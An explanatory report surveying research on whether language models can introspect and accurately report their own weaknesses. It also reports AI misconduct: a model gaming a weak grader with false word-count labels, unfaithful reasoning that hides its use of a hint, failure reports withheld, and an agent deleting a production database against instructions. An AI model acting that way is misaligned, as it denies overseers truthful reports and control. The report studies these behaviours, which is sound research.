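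Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge several limitations. They used only public evaluations and ran the models at low reasoning effort. The safest frontier models sometimes never misbehaved, which left no variation to predict, and models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. In the agent evaluations, models saw only the opening situation, so they also had to forecast how a long interaction would develop. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully distinguish a model that lacked the answer from one that withheld it. Of the 13 outcomes they specified before scoring the final test data, nine held, one held partly and three did not.

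None of the nine evaluations measures whether a model invents facts or loses track of instructions during a long task. The results are therefore strong evidence about self-description in general, but applying them to a model's account of its hallucinations requires some extrapolation.

### Questions a model expects to fail

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested more directly whether models can identify their own weaknesses, by asking them to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, with the correct answer and a reason for expecting to fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer.

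A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin because of incomplete information or errors in its training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant because the answer requires precise digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which of several "berries" is not a true berry. All three answered their own questions correctly. Their explanations were reasonable accounts of how language models go wrong, but these questions didn't cause the problems they described.

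The test was informal, and Ezra and colleagues give no counts. The task was also harder than it looks, because a model had to supply the correct answer and so couldn't ask about a fact it didn't know. It needed a question that is easier to write than to answer. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than finding the factors, so a model could have given the product and asked for a digit of each prime, but no model tried anything like this.

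Simpler questions would have worked for at least one of the 15 models in Ezra and colleagues' study. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, so it could have used that count as its question if it had been able to describe this weakness.

The main benchmark has three formal tests. In the first, models predicted which words they would associate with a given word. In the second, they predicted whether they would refuse a request, and in the third they ranked four questions by how hard they would find them. Ezra and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing.

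The best model, o4-mini, scored 63% on word associations. This overstates its ability, because most of the words offered were not in the models' own lists, so answering "no" every time would have scored above 50%. On refusals, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%. When models wrongly predicted whether they would refuse a request, they had usually predicted a refusal and then answered it. Larger models ranked difficulty correctly for about 70% of pairs, compared with about 60% for smaller ones, but reasoning models did no better than comparable models without reasoning. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

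### Knowledgeable, competent and kind

A model's account of its strengths can be just as uninformative. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as kind and cruel, and compared the results with human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. GPT-5's ratings of itself were close to people's ratings of Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*.

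The researchers also looked at traits that developers emphasise in their own documents. "Knowledgeable", "competent" and "obedient" were among the most common. Of eight models, each from a different developer, nearly all rated themselves towards the knowledgeable and competent ends of the scales. If models with very different error rates all rate themselves as knowledgeable, the rating can't help a user choose between them.

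Prama and colleagues compare these ratings with reported failures, including lawyers' filings with invented cases and an agent that deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to run destructive commands. These incidents show that a model can describe itself as careful and still cause serious damage. They don't measure how far a model's self-ratings are from its usual behaviour, because the researchers did not test the 22 models for these failures.

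The study also measured whether a model's ratings fitted together in the way human ratings of characters do. The ratings of closed commercial models were much more coherent than those of most open ones. Llama 4 rated itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous and incompetent. Some of this difference may come from the set-up. Prama and colleagues first say that every rating used the same amount of randomness, but later say that the closed models ran with none. Coherent ratings can also still be inaccurate. The researchers regard the ratings as a product of the same training that shapes the models' behaviour, not as a neutral measurement of that behaviour.

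### Models that described what they were trained to do

Some models have described their own tendencies correctly. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without any description of it. One model learned to prefer gambles to safe payments and, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it chose between lotteries. Another learned to write programs with security flaws. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of what such a model could state.

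These answers can't come from a generic picture of AI assistants, since most assistants would claim to write secure code. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in open models with a very small addition to a single layer. The models described the trained behaviour in 100% of responses about gambling and 85% of those about code. For a game in which the model tries to make a person say a secret word, they did so in 56% or 66% of responses, depending on the word.

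The researchers could produce nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. In one version, a vector chosen only to make the trained behaviour more likely also changed the model's answers about itself. The vectors for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither did much to produce the self-description linked to the other. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt a separate "self-aware" persona for each context and have no unified sense of themselves.

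Betley's results and those of Blandfort and Pawar can both hold, partly because they tested different things. Betley and colleagues used consistent examples to train in one strong tendency, which a single word could describe. Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied models as released, and asked how their behaviour varied across many situations. A model might correctly call itself risk-seeking and still be unable to predict in which of 23 subjects it will most often give in to a user.

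Hallucinating and losing track of instructions are probably more like the second case. Developers don't use thousands of consistent examples to train models to do either, and both depend heavily on the question. A model may therefore have nothing comparable to "risk-seeking" to report about them.

A model's self-description can also change in the right direction and still be too favourable. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, self-rated harmfulness rose and fell with measured harmfulness (rank correlation 0.79).

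For the trivia models, average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after the retraining, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, and most of the remaining harm came from models of the two smaller sizes. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because the harm score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, the smaller models' self-ratings improved more than their behaviour did. A developer could ask a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and treat suddenly worse self-ratings as a warning, but a good self-rating wouldn't show that the problem had gone.

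### Assessing a list of three weaknesses

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5.1 about its weaknesses and it replies, "I hallucinate, my logic drifts, and I am blind outside my training." These are the three most familiar entries in such lists. We can check whether each is true, specific to this model, current, and useful for predicting the next error.

| Entry | True? | Specific? | Current? | Predicts the next error? |
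|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hallucinate" | Yes | No | Yes, though some famous examples are out of date | No |
| "My logic drifts" | Partly | No | Yes, but the problem has weakened | Only that longer work is riskier |
| "I am blind outside my training" | Exaggerated | No | Less than it was | Hardly |

The entry "I hallucinate" is equally true of Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Gemini 4 Carbon gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. It may also lead users to look for invented references, even though a model with web search is more likely to misrepresent a real source. The entry applies to every question, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check first.

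An entry like "My logic drifts" could mean that errors build up within a task or that details get lost over a conversation, and the user needs a different remedy for each. A more useful entry would be "If you add a requirement after I have answered, I may patch my old answer when I should start again."

When a model lists "I am blind outside my training" as a weakness, it overstates a real one, since models can often follow an unfamiliar rule that the prompt spells out. The entry is also hard to use, because neither the user nor the model has a list of what was in the training data. A warning that questions about a real but obscure painting are riskier than the painting's familiar-sounding title suggests would be more useful.

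The rewritten entries describe conditions that a user can recognise, but they still aren't specific to Fable 5.1. To be specific, an entry also needs a measured rate, a date and the name of the version tested, as in "In November 2026, without tools, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly." Fable 5.1 came out in September, so it can't have learned this figure in training. It could report the figure only if someone put the test results into its context window, and Blandfort and Pawar's experiments with behavioural records suggest that another model could interpret those results at least as well.

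## Whether models can observe and report their own processing

A model that writes "I wasn't sure of that date" could be right for two reasons. It may be introspecting, meaning that its internal activity reflected the uncertainty and caused the sentence, or it may have written the sentence without introspecting, because it learned from its training text that AI assistants are often unsure of dates.

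### The test for introspection

A self-report shows introspection if it depends on the internal state it describes, and if an outside observer with the same text could not infer that state equally well. An accurate self-report may not meet these conditions. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because its developers trained it to say so, and it would give the same description if its internal state were changed.

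In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) turn the second condition into a comparison between two models. A model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. In one of their examples, a model says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". This would not show introspection if the training data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, because the stronger model could draw the same conclusion from them.

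Some apparent successes fail this comparison. In a 2025 experiment, Ji-An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 read a set of sentences and gave each one a label computed from the model's internal activity. They then showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to label new ones. It did well, but the sentences described everyday acts, some of them unethical, and the labels largely matched whether the act was ethical. The model could therefore have labeled many of the new sentences correctly from the text alone, without access to its internal activity.

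Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel repeated the experiment in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), using labels that still came from the model's internal activity but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model or better. Someone could have predicted many of the original labels by reading the sentences, without observing the model's internal activity.

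### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its reply if asked to complete "Early in 1931, the". In a separate run, the researchers had it complete the sentence. If it continued with "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct prediction was "i". The models had to predict without writing out any steps first.

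Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same kind of examples of that model's behaviour, and tested them all on new sets of questions.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
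| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage didn't come from one being a better predictor in general. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without telling it how its predictions should change. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

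Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then extracts the property it needs. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might produce "Fuji" and report "u". They did not test this mechanism, but it would explain why the method stopped working on longer replies, where the models could not beat the simple guess when predicting the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character. A model that can't simulate a whole story in advance has little chance of foreseeing an error hundreds of steps into a programming task.

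The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy, a failure that matters to users. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer after "Are you sure?", Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, was correct 76.5% of the time. Llama had learned something useful about its own sycophancy, but GPT-4o learned as much from the same records. This fits the finding in *Strangers to Themselves* that models have no detectable advantage when predicting their own behaviour.

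### Comparing a model with its near twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so Llama's behavior might be hard for GPT-4o to learn even if Llama has no access to its own internal states. A fairer comparison would use two almost identical models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used such pairs, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

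Researchers gave 21 open models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, from the probability it assigned to each sentence, and also asked it questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

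Stated preferences tended to match probabilities better when the two came from more similar models, but coming from the same model brought no extra benefit. The correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The models answered the grammar questions well above chance, so misunderstanding the question can't fully explain the result.

A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, which have no correct continuation, so the models could not have agreed on those texts because they all knew the right answer.

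A model's statements about language therefore seem to draw partly on information other than the probabilities it uses to write. Asking a model whether it would write a sentence is a poor substitute for measuring the probability it assigns to that sentence.

The results are compatible with those of *Looking Inward*, because the language study didn't train models to predict their own behaviour, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did poorly without that training. The language study still weakens the case for introspection, because *Looking Inward* didn't compare any model with a nearly identical one. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour is harder to explain without introspection, because the model's predictions partly followed its new answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result.

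### Inserting a concept

Researchers can also test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing if the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with nine Claude models. He first recorded a model's internal activity after a request such as "Tell me about poetry" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder is a pattern of numbers that represents poetry.

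In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a concept into its processing, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. On some trials he inserted a concept by adding a pattern to the activity at one layer, a stage in the model's processing. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it noticed something, and then named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that named the concept first could have inferred the insertion from its own text.

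Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an insertion in 100 trials without one. If a model noticed 20 of 100 insertions and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one, every "yes" would be right, but 80 of its 180 "no" answers would be wrong.

The model failed in several ways. After Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger insertions could make it write about the concept without recognising that anything was unusual, or make it produce garbled text.

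Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. Inserting the same patterns during unrelated questions did not produce more "yes" answers, which counts against the explanation that an inserted pattern makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Opus 4.1 also still detected 18% of insertions when the prompt let it discuss any concept if it noticed nothing, which counts against the explanation that a model claims to notice an insertion just so it can mention the concept.

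Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent details of what they claim to notice. His experiment verifies only that the model detected an insertion and named the concept, so its remark that the concept felt "overly intense" may have been made up. Lindsey had also told the model what to look for. When he instead asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

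Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model and found no false alarms in 80 control trials. The models often noticed an insertion but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". One of Lindsey's models, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, also favoured "apple" when it claimed to notice a concept that nobody had inserted. "Apple" seems to be a default guess, which suggests that noticing a change and knowing its content are separate abilities.

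Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looked for weaker signs of detection by examining the probabilities behind a Qwen model's answers as well as the answers themselves. It also describes an experiment in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a fine-tuned model that did better still, detecting up to 95.5% of insertions and naming 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. That model may have learned a skill specific to this test, so its score doesn't show that it can report other internal states.

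### Detecting that something is unusual

In Lindsey's main experiment, a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without recognising that anyone had altered its internal activity. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a third kind of trial, in which they changed nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

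Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could only choose between an insertion and nothing, but they also often reported an insertion when the researchers had only changed the prompt. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as an option, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an insertion. Llama tended to report an insertion, and Qwen tended to report neither.

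This is good evidence that success on the original test doesn't demonstrate knowledge of internal interference, at least in these models. They may still have some introspection, because a model might register an unusual state without knowing its source. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used. In a separate experiment, those models could accurately repeat a sentence and name an unrelated concept he had inserted while they read it, so they weren't simply mistaking insertions for text.

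Singh and colleagues require more than a correct report. They ask whether the model forms a representation about its own state or whether the state just triggers an answer. A few lines of code could correctly print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold, without monitoring the system in any richer sense. Lindsey's criteria also include a representation about the model's own state, though he acknowledges that he did not demonstrate it directly.

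A user who wants warnings about errors may not care whether the detection mechanism is that simple, but most errors aren't anomalies of this kind. When a model invents a birthday, it is continuing text in the ordinary way, with no outside pattern added to its activity, so a mechanism that detects insertions might never be triggered.

### Explaining how it reached an answer

People who ask a model why it made a mistake are asking about the process that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with its internal computation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and it correctly answered 95.

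One path inside the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, using the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and the model combined the two results. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

The explanation gives a correct method for addition, but Claude did not use that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Training would not necessarily connect the two. If the model had got the sum wrong, it could have attributed the error to a forgotten carry, even though it never carried anything.

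The reasoning a model writes before its answer can misrepresent how it reached that answer, even though the model can use that reasoning to get there. Researchers gave Claude a problem that required finding the cosine of a large number and then multiplying it by 5. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine without tools, but the researchers told it that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. Claude worked backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine directly.

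On an easier problem, which required computing the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps did match its internal computation. Written reasoning can therefore be faithful or misleading, but a few traced cases can't establish how often each occurs. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Confessions

A model may have the information it needs to report a failure but not report it, because a reply that sounds successful earns more reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, the confession, after its main answer.

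In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats can still earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

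In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that counts poorly. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that deceives the grader of its answer might not deceive the second grader, which scores its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the first grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. If a false denial in the confession also works 50% of the time, honesty has the higher expected reward as long as the second grader accepts an honest admission more than half the time. That should be easy to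 achieve, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for the main answers and the confessions. The model increasingly exploited the grader's poor counting in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate and eventually covered nearly every violation. This is encouraging, but the instructions concerned word counts, so the admissions were unusually easy to check.

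Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI appears to count these cases as a share of all answers rather than as a share of violations. If a model broke the rules in 10 of 100 answers and confessed to 6 of those violations, this measure would be 4%, even though the model failed to confess to 40% of its violations.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's research paper, gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination:

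| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published shares add up to only 95.3%. On these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to hallucinating after about 21% of the answers that contained no hallucination. Roughly one confession in five was a false alarm. A lawyer who would check the flagged citations anyway might accept that. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Results also varied between evaluations, and in one of the 12 that OpenAI ran, the model confessed to fewer than half its violations.

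OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Making the model more honest can't fix the second problem. If a model learned a wrong date from its training text, it will probably judge an answer containing that date to be correct and honestly report that in its confession. A grader without an answer key can't correct it either, and OpenAI designed the method to work without one.

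The format has a similar limitation. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer honestly about the instructions it lists but reveal nothing about a problem nobody thought to ask about. They suggest that written reasoning may better expose such problems.

A confession may also involve no introspection. Anyone with the letter could count the words in its first sentence. But the confessing model has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer and can draw on its earlier internal activity, which might give it an advantage over an outside reader. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether confessions are more accurate about a model's own answers than about another model's, which is the comparison needed to show introspection.

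### Which failures a model could report

Whether a model can report a failure depends on what evidence of it is available when it writes the report.

| Failure | Evidence available to the model | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated length or format | The instruction and the answer, if both are in the context window | Count or test with a program |
| Skipping a step or hiding a failed search | The record of its actions | Read the log |
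| Guessing an obscure fact | Sometimes an internal signal of uncertainty | Look it up |
| Repeating a falsehood learned in training | None that marks it as false | Look it up |
| Misdescribing how it got an answer | Internal activity that its explanation may not draw on | Trace the computation |
| Often giving in to users | No record of other conversations | Test it many times |

Failures in the first two rows are the best candidates for self-report because the model can detect them by comparing pieces of text it already has. The main difficulty is getting it to report the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to mention that a search tool was unavailable is an example. But the model cannot make this comparison if the original instruction has dropped out of the context window.

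Token probabilities and internal signals that a name is familiar give some indication of whether a model knows an answer or is guessing, but they are sometimes wrong. Before relying on a model's warnings that it may be guessing, a developer would have to compare them with checked answers to the same kind of question.

For the last three rows, asking the model to be more honest or to think harder gives it no new evidence. It could search for a disputed date or read test results, but then the check comes from the search or the test. Even a model with perfect access to its internal activity would find only that it was confident about the date. It would still need a calendar, an archive or a witness to find out that the date was wrong.
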